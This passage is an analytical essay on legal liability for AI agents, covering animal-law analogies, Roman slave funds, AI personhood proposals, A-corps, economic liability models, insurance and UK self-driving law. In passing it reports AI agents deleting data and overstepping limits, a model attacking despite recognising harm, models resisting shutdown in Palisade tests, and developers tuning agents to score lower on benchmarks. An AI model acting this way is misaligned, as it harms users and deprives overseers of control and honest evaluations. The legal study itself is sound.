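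The scienter rule is hard to apply to tendencies that all agents share. If every coding agent occasionally deletes something it shouldn't, the tendency isn't abnormal for its kind. The House of Lords faced a similar problem in *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), under a 1971 English statute that replaced the common-law rules. Something terrified three horses, which broke out of their field and ran onto a main road, where one hit a car. Most horses would bolt if frightened enough. By three to two, the judges held the keepers liable without fault, because the statute also covers behaviour that is normal for a species only in particular circumstances. An agent that respects its limits until it gets stuck on a long task would fit that description quite well.

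In Harvard's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf*, the law lecturer Jordi Weinstock compares AI agents to animals. Weinstock rates an agent on how dangerous it is and on its "domesticity", meaning how far a responsible person controls it.

| Animal | Danger | Clear owner | Weinstock's AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | Low | Yes | An airline chatbot that offers a discount the airline doesn't want to honour |
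| Pitbull | High | Yes | An AI system that a military uses |
| Fox | Low | No | A coding agent that spreads false rumours about someone who rejected its work |
| Wolf | High | No | An agent that empties a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet |

Much of an agent's danger comes from what people give it access to. Weinstock says access to money makes an agent much more dangerous, and this is true even if the model stays the same. Unlike a dog's owner, who usually cannot make the dog's bite less dangerous, a deployer can make an agent less dangerous by taking away its payment card.

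Animal law does not solve the problem that the wolves and foxes present. A person who keeps a wolf in the garden is strictly liable for it, but Weinstock's wolf has no keeper. Weinstock expects some agents to act through so many layers of other agents that nobody can connect the harm to a person, and others to keep running after everyone has forgotten them, like stray dogs. Strict liability doesn't help a victim who cannot find a defendant. As an equivalent of the dog collar, Weinstock suggests that a bank's website could refuse any agent that does not identify its owner.

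Where an agent has an owner, the scienter rule would make published tests important. A company that gives Mythos 5 a long security task after October 2026 has reason to know what Järviniemi and colleagues found. The rule also gives a company some incentive not to test its agents, because without tests it will know less about their dangers. The "reason to know" standard limits that incentive, but it works better for dogs, whose bad temper neighbours can see, than for an agent whose behaviour is recorded only in its deployer's logs.

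## Proposals to give AI agents legal status in degrees

Roman law classed slaves as property, but many ran shops, captained merchant ships and bought goods on credit. Roman lawyers had to decide how much a master owed when a slave, who had no legal standing, made a deal. Some writers on AI have borrowed their answer because an AI agent that buys and sells for a firm also has no legal standing, even though it shares little else with an enslaved person.

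### The slave's fund

A master could let a slave manage a *peculium*, a fund of money or goods that still legally belonged to the master. Mukherjee and Chang explain that a master who had ordered a transaction owed the whole debt. If he had not ordered it, but it related to the slave's management of the fund, he owed at most the fund's value.

Suppose a slave with a fund of 10,000 sesterces buys wine on credit for 15,000, and the wine turns to vinegar. If the master ordered the purchase, he owes the seller 15,000. If he did not, he owes at most 10,000, and the seller loses at least 5,000. The master can first deduct anything the slave owes him, so a debt of 2,000 would leave the seller with 8,000.

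The arrangement suited trade because a cautious seller could ask about the fund before giving credit. It would have helped in the Davos case, where the organisers could have asked Heyneman to confirm the 24,000-franc sponsorship if they had been able to see that his agent had a fund of only 5,000 francs.

The fund did not cover wrongs such as theft or damage to property, for which the master chose between paying the victim and handing over the slave. Handing over an AI agent would be worth very little to a victim, since anyone with the model can make another copy. A pedestrian or a hire-car customer also has no chance to check an agent's fund before it harms them. The peculium therefore suits an agent's contracts better than its accidents.

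### Trustees, electronic persons and partial capacity

Lawrence Solum's essay *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992) asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee, which holds and manages property for another person's benefit. Banks already serve as trustees, so a trustee need not be human. But a trustee who mismanages the property must repay the loss, and an AI would have no money of its own. Solum suggested that insurance could cover such losses instead. The proposal would give an AI only enough legal status to run a simple trust.

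In a February 2017 resolution, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a broader status. In the long run, the most sophisticated autonomous robots might become "electronic persons", responsible for making good the damage they cause. The resolution also suggested compulsory insurance, a compensation fund, and a registration number linking each robot to its fund. Manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who paid into the fund might have limited liability. It also said that a trainer's responsibility should be greater the more autonomous the robot was and the longer its training, which seems hard to reconcile with limiting the trainer's liability.

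In April 2018, more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law and ethics signed an open letter against making robots "electronic persons". They said that the Parliament had overestimated what robots could do, but that objection has dated more than their legal one. A company is a legal person, but people direct and represent it, and the signatories saw nobody who would do the same for a robot. The Commission never proposed the new status, and in 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems did not need legal personality.

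In *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?* (2018), the German legal theorist Gunther Teubner proposed giving software agents partial legal capacity, only enough to act for someone else. German law already recognises partial legal capacity, which lets an unborn child inherit, for example, without having the other rights of a person. Teubner's proposal would close the gap that Waltermann describes in German contract law when software causes a breach. A German business is already liable for the fault of the people it uses to perform a contract, and it would be liable for software too if the software counted as such a helper.

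Diana Mocanu's *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems* (2022) extends this idea to countries whose law has no category of partial capacity. Mocanu treats personhood as a bundle of separate rights and duties, which lawmakers can assign one at a time. They already do this for children, who can own a house but cannot sell it without an adult's involvement. *Legal Personhood for Models Novelli et al and Mocanu*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that Mocanu largely endorses an earlier framework by Claudio Novelli, Giorgio Bongiovanni and Giovanni Sartor. This approach is flexible, but it doesn't determine which rights and duties an AI agent should have. What matters most to a victim is whether the agent has money to pay compensation.

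### Banteka's inverted scale

Nadia Banteka, a law professor at Florida State University, argues in *Legal Personhood and AI* (2024) that an AI system should have a narrower bundle of legal rights and duties the more it has the characteristics that courts might look for, such as autonomy, awareness and intentionality. Banteka's inverted scale has one axis for those characteristics and another for the quantity and quality of the system's rights and duties. It reverses the approach that seems natural if personhood comes in degrees, which is to give an agent more of it as the agent becomes more autonomous, as the law does with a growing child.

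The reason is that an agent with broad legal status could owe the damages itself, which might shield its developer. On the ordinary scale, developers would be most protected when their agents were most autonomous and they had the least control. *Examining Batenka's Legal Personhood Framework for Models*, another LessWrong post (which misspells Banteka's name), illustrates this with two versions of a power cut. In one, a model tells a user how to take down the local grid, and in the other, a more autonomous model takes it down unprompted. The ordinary scale would make the developer liable only in the first case, and Banteka's only in the second.

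The inverted scale gives developers a better reason to test their most autonomous models. The case for giving simple systems any status is less clear. When a person controls each step, there is already someone to sue under the ordinary rules, and shielding the developer would leave the victim of the first power cut worse off. Banteka makes a good case for denying personhood to autonomous agents, but doesn't show a need to grant it to simple ones.

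The post raises a different objection, that the developer may be bankrupt, unknown or itself an AI system. Another concern in the post is that the inverted scale might deny protection to a system that could suffer, precisely because it was more aware. Lawmakers could address that concern separately, just as they protect animals from cruelty without letting them own property or be sued.

### Counting agents

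All these proposals assume that a court can tell which agent did the damage. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses a story set in 2030 to show how hard this could be. A home assistant offers to speed up a slow internet connection, and the user accepts. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of cheap open-source agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. The cheap agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the agent that approved the connection.

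Counting the 17 copies as one agent or as 17 would be a guess, because they started out identical but each had its own task and memory. The model behind an agent can also change while the agent is working, so the agent may have none of its original parts left by the time of a lawsuit.

Arbel and colleagues separate two problems. "Thin" identity means connecting an action to the human behind it. "Thick" identity means sorting the software into lasting units, each with coherent goals, so that a penalty reaches whatever caused the harm. They illustrate thick identity with identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If the twins care only that one of them succeeds, no matter which, punishing either alone will not work, and the law has to treat them as a single agent.

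Their solution is the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI agents run. It could own property, make contracts and be sued. The agent in charge would hold a secret digital key and could issue narrower permissions to others, such as authority to spend up to $100. A court would not have to count the agents, because anything done with the company's key would be the company's act. The company also could not argue that an agent had acted for its own purposes, as an employer can with an employee. An A-corp also meets the open letter's objection, since identifiable people own it.

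The keys would work well for contracts and payments, which need a signature, but accidents and break-ins usually happen without one. The agents in the story got onto the contractor's network with a default password, and the agent at PocketOS used a stray token that didn't identify its user. Arbel and colleagues say that without the company's certificate, the A-corp has legally done nothing. Taken literally, that rule would protect an A-corp's assets whenever its agents did damage without signing.

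Lawmakers could write an exception, but someone would still have to trace the unsigned act. The scheme therefore depends heavily on banks, websites and suppliers of computing power turning away agents without credentials. Those checks would help identify the person behind an agent even if the agent had no legal status.

The table sets out where the money would come from under each modern proposal.

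| Proposal | What the agent would own | Who would provide the money | What happens when it runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solum's AI trustee | The trust's property, held for the beneficiaries | Whoever set up the trust, with an insurer covering mistakes | The beneficiaries bear the rest |
| Electronic persons | Left open, but possibly a registered fund | The manufacturer, programmer, owner or user | The victim bears the rest if the contributors' liability is capped |
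| Teubner's partial capacity | Nothing | The business using the agent | There is no separate fund, and the business owes the full amount |
| Mocanu's gradient | Whatever lawmakers include in the bundle | Whomever lawmakers choose | It depends on whether the bundle includes limited liability |
| Banteka's inverted scale | Less as autonomy grows | For highly autonomous agents, the firm behind them | The firm remains liable |
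| A-corp | Money, other property and computing power | Its human owners, then its own earnings | The owners lose their stake, and the victim usually bears the rest |

### Whether a fund would shield the firm

Suppose an A-corp with $50,000 causes a stranger $400,000 in losses through injury, and a court treats what its agents did as a wrong. The A-corp pays its $50,000. The stranger can claim the remaining $350,000 from the A-corp's owner if the owner was careless, because Arbel and colleagues would keep people liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented. Otherwise, the stranger bears that loss.

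That result is better or worse depending on the rule it replaces. Under ordinary negligence law, a stranger injured when everybody was careful gets nothing, so $50,000 is an improvement. Under Lior's version of employers' liability, the stranger would get the full $400,000 from whoever controlled the agent. An owner who can lose only $50,000 also has less reason to prevent large losses.

Arbel and colleagues defend limited liability partly because it would encourage people to use A-corps. They accept that experience may show it to be too generous, in which case the law could make owners pay more. They also rely on courts to "pierce the veil" by making owners pay when a company has too little capital or serves as a cover for fraud.

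One of the cases they cite, *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), shows that an owner may be able to limit liability by splitting a business into small companies. A New York taxi ran over a pedestrian. The company that owned it had two cabs and the legal minimum of $10,000 in insurance, and its owner allegedly controlled ten such companies. New York's highest court held that this was not enough to make him personally liable, and said it was up to the legislature to raise the insurance minimum if it was too low. Splitting agents among thousands of small companies would be cheaper than splitting up a taxi fleet. Arbel and colleagues expect registration costs and capital requirements to discourage this, but these will work only if they are high enough.

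Minimum capital has the same weakness. A German limited company needs share capital of €25,000, which would cover little of the loss if an agent wiped the records of a hundred businesses. Compulsory insurance can provide much more, and an insurer can charge more for agents with a bad record. But an agent doesn't have to be a legal person for insurance to cover the harm it does. Most countries require drivers to have insurance for the harm they do with their cars, without giving the cars legal status.

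The most reliable protection is to keep the firm fully liable alongside the agent, as Waltermann's argument allows. Victims could then collect from the agent's fund first and recover any shortfall from the firm. This answers the objection that personhood would shield firms from liability, but it also removes most of the reason for personhood, since victims could sue the firm without it. A fund might still speed up payment or help when the firm is abroad.

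*Property/Personhood and AI* (2024) questions the comparison with companies more directly. Companies keep their assets separate from their owners', partly so that people can invest without risking their homes. The chapter argues that AI systems do not need this separation in the same way, and that it could encourage carelessness. Companies are also subject to rules about how they are run, and AI systems would need equivalent rules. A firm that wants to limit its losses from an agent can already set up an ordinary subsidiary under existing rules.

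### Whether sanctions would deter software

Many Roman slaves had a strong reason to look after their fund, because they hoped to buy their freedom with it. Arbel and colleagues think AI agents would also have a reason to protect their assets, whether or not they are conscious, because almost any goal requires money and computing power. An agent that pursues a goal competently will therefore avoid acts that lead a court to take these resources away. Arbel and colleagues have built an online simulation in which language models change their behaviour as the legal consequences change.

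A model that responds to a penalty described in a short exercise may not respond to one during a long task. Claude Mythos 5 usually recognised the harm when researchers asked about it but often attacked anyway. It could presumably predict a fine just as accurately and still attack.

Penalties may also come too late to deter some agents. An agent that has to book a flight this afternoon will have finished long before a court rules, and losing money next year would not interfere with its task. Deterrence is more plausible for an agent that runs a warehouse for years and needs to buy next year's stock. Copies could weaken deterrence further. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which some models resisted being shut down, and resisted more when told that no other copy would ever run. If that pattern is general, a penalty that stops one copy may have little effect while others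 continue.

Arbel and colleagues also rely on selection. A-corps that keep losing lawsuits will run out of money, and users will choose models that do not bankrupt their companies. Selection could work even if no agent ever responded to a threat, because the people choosing and training the models would. But it would require many accidents, and the victims of the companies that failed would often go unpaid.

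### American states that forbid AI personhood

Several American states have ruled out personhood for AI before any court has granted it. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2025) describes statutes in Idaho (2022) and Utah (2024) that stop courts, agencies and lawmakers from recognising AI, animals, nature or inanimate objects as legal persons. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. According to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, supporters of such laws worry that companies would use personhood to evade responsibility.

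Two more recent bills have made less progress:

- **Ohio, House Bill 469.** The House technology committee held hearings in October and November 2025, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page. The Ohio House still listed the bill as in committee in April 2026, and it will lapse if it does not pass before the legislative session ends this December.
- **Oklahoma, House Bill 3546.** LegiPlex's *Oklahoma House Bill HB3546* shows that the bill left the House in March 2026 and went to a committee in April. The last action on LegiList's *HB 3546* page, on 21 April, made it available for a floor vote. It seems to have gone no further. In June, its sponsor told High Plains Public Radio, for *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026), that he would look for ways to bring back some of his AI proposals.

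Besides denying AI systems legal personhood, the Ohio bill would stop them from owning property, leading a business or bearing liability, according to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025). That would rule out both an agent with its own fund and an A-corp. The sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, wants to end "it wasn't me, the AI did it" as a defence, according to Ohio Capital Journal's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025).

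A ban on AI personhood only partly prevents deployers from avoiding liability. A deployer in Idaho can still argue that it took reasonable care and could not have foreseen what its agent did, because that defence does not depend on the agent being a person. If the defence succeeds, the victim gets no compensation.

The bans may also be easy to get around. ECGI's *Personhood for AI Coming to a Jurisdiction Near You* notes that Wyoming has allowed "algorithmically managed" limited liability companies since 2021, and Tennessee since 2022. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that software could control such a company through its founding agreement, even under ordinary company law. The company would be the legal person and the software would make its decisions, so a statute that only denied personhood to the software might not apply.

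## Economic models of who should pay as autonomy rises

Economists who study accidents mostly look for the liability rule that leads people to take precautions worth their cost, and to do a risky activity only as much as its benefits justify, rather than asking who deserves blame. A precaution is worth its cost if it reduces the expected loss (the size of the loss multiplied by its probability) by more than it costs. On this test, Railway should pay for the PocketOS deletion if delaying deletions would have prevented it at little cost, whether or not anyone at Railway deserved blame.

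Care level is how cautiously someone does something, and activity level is how much of it they do. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a truck driver who takes a longer, prettier route to the grocery store. The extra miles put more pedestrians at risk, but few judges would let a jury call that choice careless. Under strict liability, the driver would pay for any accident on those miles, which would give them a reason to take the short route. For an AI agent, care level includes testing it and restricting its access, and activity level is the number of jobs it gets.

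The cheapest cost avoider is the party that can reduce expected losses at the lowest cost. Often several parties can help reduce them, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that any of these parties that faces no liability will tend to invest too little in prevention.

### A worked example

Suppose each run of an agent carries a 2% risk of a $100,000 loss, for an expected loss of $2,000. The deployer could have someone check and approve the agent's steps, or the developer could build in a safeguard. The table shows each precaution separately.

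| Autonomy | Precaution | Cost per run | Risk that remains | Reduction in expected loss | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Human approval | $100 | 0.5% | $1,500 | $1,400 |
| Low | Developer safeguard | $300 | 1% | $1,000 | $700 |
| High | Human approval | $900 | 1.5% | $500 | −$400 |
| High | Developer safeguard | $300 | 1% | $1,000 | $700 |

When autonomy is low, having the deployer approve the agent's actions prevents more harm for the money than the developer's safeguard does, so the deployer is the cheapest cost avoider. When autonomy is high, the agent may take hundreds of steps before anyone looks, so review takes much longer and still misses more. Approval then costs more than it saves, while the safeguard works as well as before. This strengthens the case for making the developer liable, even though the developer's conduct has not changed and nobody has become more blameworthy.

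Using one precaution also reduces the benefit of adding the other. If the safeguard halves the remaining risk, adding it to approval at low autonomy would cost $300 but save only $250. An efficient rule would then encourage approval alone at low autonomy and the safeguard alone at high autonomy.

Approval is only one of the deployer's precautions, and others remain cheap even when the agent is highly autonomous. PocketOS, for instance, could have kept a recent backup outside Railway. The example therefore supports moving some, but not all, liability from deployers to developers.

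Developers may also have a reason to install the safeguard when only deployers are liable. A deployer should be willing to pay $300 more for a safer agent if that agent reduces its expected damages by $1,000 per run. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a supply chain in which the provider of an AI model bears no liability. The provider chooses how much to invest in safety, then bargains over its fee with competing firms that bear the cost of accidents. This bargaining can reward safety only if those firms can tell a safer model from a riskier one. It also doesn't protect strangers whose losses no firm in the chain has to pay for.

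### Models built for cars and robots

Many writers on self-driving cars recommend strict liability for manufacturers. Shavell (2019), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, found that it might change nothing. Shavell assumes that every car is fully autonomous, that every accident involves two cars and costs each side the same amount, that buyers know how safe each car is, and that competition keeps prices down to costs. The expected number of accidents between two owners, A and B, is then:

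k × (A's mileage) × (B's mileage) × q

Here k reflects how often their paths cross per mile, and q is the probability of an accident each time they meet. Buying a safer car lowers q.

In Shavell's example, A and B will meet 50 times with a 0.3% chance of an accident each time, so they can expect 0.15 accidents. Each accident costs each of them $25,000. For an extra $1,000, A could buy a car that lowers the chance to 0.25%, which would prevent 0.025 accidents and save the two of them $1,250. But A bears only half the losses and would save only $625, so A doesn't buy the safer car.

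Strict liability for owners leaves A bearing only $25,000 of the accident's $50,000 cost, because A pays for B's $25,000 loss but receives $25,000 for their own. If the manufacturers are liable instead, they pass the cost on in a charge per mile, and each owner still bears $25,000 per accident. Shavell proposes that owners or manufacturers pay the damages to the state. A would then bear the full $50,000, half as their own loss and half as a payment for B's, and would buy the safer car. Victims would rely on their own insurance. Both sides would save money by hiding the accident, but Shavell expects the cars' electronic records to prevent that.

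This result depends on each side being both injurer and victim. That is roughly true of two firms whose purchasing agents trade with each other, but not of a customer waiting for a hire car. Shavell accepts that where injurers and victims are different people, ordinary strict liability may work tolerably well if careless victims cannot recover damages. His warning therefore applies to only some accidents involving AI agents.

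*Automatorts* (Talley 2019, preliminary draft) considers self-driving cars that share the road with people. The designer decides in advance what fraction of dangerous situations the software can handle, and each increase in that fraction costs more than the last. The software always avoids an accident in the situations it can handle. In all others it behaves erratically, and only the other person's care can prevent a crash. A court can ask whether the designer covered enough situations, but it would not make sense to ask whether the software was careful at the moment of the accident.

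In Talley's model, strict liability fails if victims can recover damages however careless they were. Pedestrians who are sure of full compensation take no care, and designers overspend to make up for it, though real pedestrians have other reasons to avoid being hit. Negligence judged at the design stage can do better, as can strict liability with a defence that the victim was careless. Either rule may need higher damages, because a designer otherwise ignores what pedestrians spend on keeping clear of its cars. If keeping clear costs a pedestrian $50 per encounter and still leaves a 1% chance of an accident, damages would have to rise by $50 ÷ 0.01, or $5,000.

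People harmed by AI agents often cannot take precautions, so much of this fine-tuning matters less for them. Talley's point about timing applies well to AI agents and helps explain the pattern in the worked example. As software makes more decisions, the people who design it are increasingly the ones who can take useful precautions.

Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, propose a rule that they call manufacturer residual liability. A careless operator pays, and a careless victim bears the loss. If both were careful, the manufacturer pays, even if the robot had no defect. They write the expected loss as:

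(w × z ÷ r) × p × L

The operator's use of the robot is w, the victim's activity is z, and the manufacturer's spending on research is r. The probability of an accident, p, falls as the operator and the victim take more care, and L is the size of the loss. A manufacturer that pays for the remaining accidents will minimise the sum of its research spending and the expected loss from accidents by setting r equal to the square root of w × z × p × L. If the operator's use quadruples, research spending should double.

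Guerra and colleagues chose this formula partly for convenience, so no one should use the square root to set a budget. The reasoning behind it is more robust, because research done once protects every later use. A safeguard that costs $3 million to develop costs $300 per run over 10,000 runs and $30 per run over 100,000. The developer's cost of preventing each accident therefore falls as deployers use the agent more widely.

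Under this rule, operators and victims who take care expect to pay nothing, so they do too much of the risky activity. Guerra and colleagues would correct this for operators by charging them a fee for each use to cover the manufacturer's expected liability. AI developers could easily add such a fee, since many already charge by use.

The rule has two gaps when applied to AI agents. Guerra and colleagues exclude robots that no human operator controls at all, because the operator then has no opportunity to be careless. They also treat the manufacturer as a single firm, so their model cannot divide a loss between Anthropic and Anysphere.

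*Delegation Rights* (2026) models AI agents specifically and divides responsibility among firms, but its model does not lead to a unique liability rule. It suggests that the party best placed to prevent, monitor or control a risk should answer for it. The agent's provider would be responsible when the agent exceeds its instructions, the platform it acts on for careless security, and the account holder for deliberate misuse or for knowingly overriding a required warning.

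Under that division, Anysphere and Railway would probably be liable for the PocketOS deletion. PocketOS would avoid liability, because leaving a token in a file is careless but not deliberate. That seems too lenient, since a deployer that never pays for carelessness has less reason to keep backups.

### When the firm cannot pay

These calculations assume that whoever is liable can pay the damages. A defendant that can't is called judgment-proof, and damages beyond what it owns do not deter it further. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The expected losses below follow from his figures.

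| Safety regime | Cost | Risk | Expected loss to everyone | Expected loss to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

Comprehensive safety is best for society, but under strict liability a developer that minimizes its expected costs chooses the basic regime. That regime costs it a total of $60 million, compared with $75 million for the advanced regime.

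Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives a better incentive here because a developer that takes enough care can escape liability. His figures support this only in part. If a court requires advanced safety, the developer complies because the $50 million cost is less than the $60 million cost of not complying. If the court requires comprehensive safety, complying costs $200 million, and the developer does better by choosing the basic regime and risking bankruptcy. Complying would be cheaper only if the developer had more than $30 billion in assets.

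In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) finds little evidence that the largest AI developers are judgment-proof in the usual sense, and worries more about their race for market share and their founders' overconfidence. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) notes that many AI legal services, by contrast, come from early-stage companies that have limited funds and often limit their liability by contract. Moving liability from a wealthy deployer to the start-up that built its agent could therefore weaken deterrence, even if the start-up is the cheapest cost avoider.

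Gabriel Weil, the law professor who commented on the Hugging Face attack, argued in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should add punitive damages when a model causes a smaller harm that could easily have been far worse. These damages would charge developers for the risk of catastrophes they could never pay for. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for outrageous conduct, but Weil would award them without proof of malice or recklessness.

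Suppose releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $100 million. Suppose it also carries a 10% chance of a $1 million accident that reveals the same danger. Adding $1 billion to the damages for the smaller accident would make the developer expect to pay the $100 million it would otherwise avoid paying.

A jury would have to estimate the probability of something that had never happened, and a modest error would change the award by hundreds of millions of dollars. American constitutional law is another obstacle, and one that a state legislature could not simply remove. As Talley notes, the Supreme Court treats punitive damages as suspect once they are about ten times the compensation, and in this example they are 1,000 times as large.

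Weil also favours strict liability. He argues that a developer cannot be held liable for negligence if it took every known precaution and then released a model whose behaviour nobody could predict. Ramakrishnan replies that a court can find the release itself careless if the remaining risk was too great. Courts can do this, but a jury then has to weigh the model's benefits against its dangers. Under strict liability, the developer has to weigh them before the release.

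### What insurers cover and exclude

Insurance makes money available for victims, but it can make the insured firm less careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers can offset it by charging riskier customers more, inspecting them, and making them pay part of each loss. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, argues that insurance reduces harm only when these measures outweigh the moral hazard.

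When Trout wrote in December 2025, few insurance policies mentioned AI, but brokers expected existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far. Errors-and-omissions insurance for technology firms might pay if a carelessly built agent put a bug in a customer's code. General liability insurance might pay if an agent built into a product injured someone or damaged physical property, so it would be less useful if an agent deleted a database. Insurers were also writing more AI exclusions, and Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording in the United States, was preparing exclusions for generative AI.

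Catastrophes are largely uninsured. Trout reports that existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and that they cap the payout on each claim. A policy with a cap of $5 million per claim pays at most $5 million for a single data breach, even if the breach leads to 50 lawsuits. Trout recommends requiring the major developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised insurer they jointly own.

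Insurance encourages precautions only if the insurer can observe them. In the worked example, a fair premium is $2,000 per run without the safeguard and $1,000 with it, so a $300 safeguard pays for itself. If the insurer cannot tell which agents have the safeguard, it has to charge the same premium for all of them, and the incentive disappears. Li, writing as an actuary in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, says that agents leave sparse records and do not behave the same way every time, which makes their risk hard to price.

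### Hidden capability and token approval

If lawmakers tied liability to a measurement of an agent's capability or autonomy, firms would have a reason to manipulate the measurement.

Suppose a statute made developers strictly liable for any agent that scored above a set level on a benchmark. A developer near that level could train its agent to score lower, or not run the benchmark. Negligence law already creates a milder form of this incentive. Ramakrishnan points out that a record of testing can help a claimant prove what caused the harm and show that the company knew of the danger, which may also expose the company to punitive damages.

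Mukherjee and Chang describe how internal risk assessments could be used in the Hand formula, a test from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) that treats a defendant as careless if a precaution would have cost less than the expected loss it would have prevented. In their example, a memo showing that the developer had rejected a $300 safeguard that would have saved $1,000 per run would be strong evidence of carelessness.

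Not testing also carries a legal risk, since Mukherjee and Chang regard a failure to test rigorously as strong evidence of carelessness. But a claimant may never learn that a company skipped a test, whereas a court can order the company to hand over a bad result. Courts could hold missing tests against a company, as Yao proposes they do with missing logs. Ramakrishnan thinks liability alone cannot solve the problem and wants regulators or independent experts to make sure that developers investigate the risks.

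Tying liability to autonomy would encourage token approval. If the developer pays when an agent acts alone, and the deployer pays when a person approved the action, the developer has a reason to add an approval button. At high autonomy a real review costs $900 per run, but clicking "yes" costs almost nothing and prevents no harm. The expected loss is still $2,000, but the deployer now bears it. Unless deployers notice and demand a safer agent, the developer no longer has a reason to spend $300 on the safeguard.

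*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a similar problem in current law, which exposes the person who approves the last step to liability but not the designer of the faulty component. The residual liability rule has the same weakness. Guerra and colleagues count ignoring a robot's alerts as operator negligence and expect manufacturers to build in ways of proving it. A manufacturer whose robot sends 50 alerts an hour can be fairly sure that the operator will ignore some of them. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) warns of "accountability theatre", in which companies produce paperwork without becoming safer.

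Courts could reduce developers' incentive to use token human approval by asking whether the reviewer had a real chance to prevent the harm. Relevant evidence would include how long the reviewer had, what the screen showed, and how often reviewers refused. A reviewer who approves 400 commands an hour and has never rejected one provides little protection, so their approval is a poor reason to shift liability away from the developer.

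## Driving automation, where liability already moves with autonomy

A reviewer who approves 400 commands an hour is in much the same position as a driver whose car has steered itself for two hours. Both are supposed to catch rare mistakes, and both tend to stop paying attention. Cars that need this kind of supervision have been on sale for about a decade, so lawmakers, juries and prosecutors have already had to decide who is responsible when the person and the software both fail.

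### The point at which the car is driving

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels.

| Level | What the system does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brakes briefly in an emergency | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Do the rest and supervise |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road constantly |
| 3 | Does all the driving in set conditions | Take over when the car signals |
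| 4 | Does all the driving in set conditions and stops safely if something goes wrong | Nothing while the system is on |
| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a person could | Nothing |

The legally important step is from Level 2 to Level 3. At Level 2 the person is still the driver, however well the car steers, because they must watch the road and correct the system. At Level 3 the system is driving, and the person may look away until the car signals them to take over. A Level 3 system has more autonomy than a Level 2 system but is not necessarily more capable. A Level 2 system may handle city streets that a Level 3 system built for motorway traffic jams could not.

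### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets about the same threshold without using the SAE levels. Under section 1, a vehicle travels autonomously if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. The government can authorise a vehicle only if it can travel this way safely and legally.

Authorisation applies to particular features. 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that the government must specify how a person switches each feature on and off, where and in what circumstances it may drive, and whether it needs a person in the vehicle who can take over. Every authorised vehicle must also have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for how the vehicle drives. SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* adds that a public register will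 name this company, and that a licensed operator must oversee any vehicle that travels with nobody in charge on board.

Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), protects the "user-in-charge", a person in a position to control the vehicle who is not controlling it because an authorised feature is on. If the car runs a red light while she reads a book, she commits no offence. The company doesn't commit the offence either, but the regulator can fine it, order it to fix the problem or suspend the authorisation. Hiding safety information is a separate crime by the company.

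The immunity covers only the way the vehicle is driven. A drunk user-in-charge still breaks drink-driving law, and someone who parks illegally and walks away still gets the ticket. A user also loses the immunity by tampering with the car so that the feature works outside its authorised area, or by ignoring a "transition demand", the car's signal that she must take control within a set time.

Once that time runs out, a court treats her as the driver and judges what she actually did. If she slept through the signal, it treats her as a driver who did nothing to control a car travelling at 70 miles an hour. An exception applies if she doesn't take over and the car fails to respond as its authorisation requires, for example by not slowing to a safe stop. She has to produce some evidence that the car failed in this way, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

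The immunity can also continue after the user-in-charge takes control. Suppose the car drifts into a bus lane and she takes the wheel a second later. She is not guilty of an offence that results from the car's mistake, provided she then drives as a careful and competent driver would. But she has to prove that she was the user-in-charge at the relevant moment, and she will usually need the car's data to do so.

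### Who pays the victim

A separate law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, determines who compensates an injured pedestrian. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the victim, who need not prove that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the carmaker.

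The insurer must still prove a defect or carelessness to recover what it paid, so the 2018 Act moves the hardest legal question from the victim to the insurer. An insurer is much better equipped to deal with that question than an injured pedestrian, since it has lawyers and sees many similar accidents. The 2018 Act covers death, injury and property damage, but not purely financial loss, and an insurer can reduce the payment if the victim was careless too.

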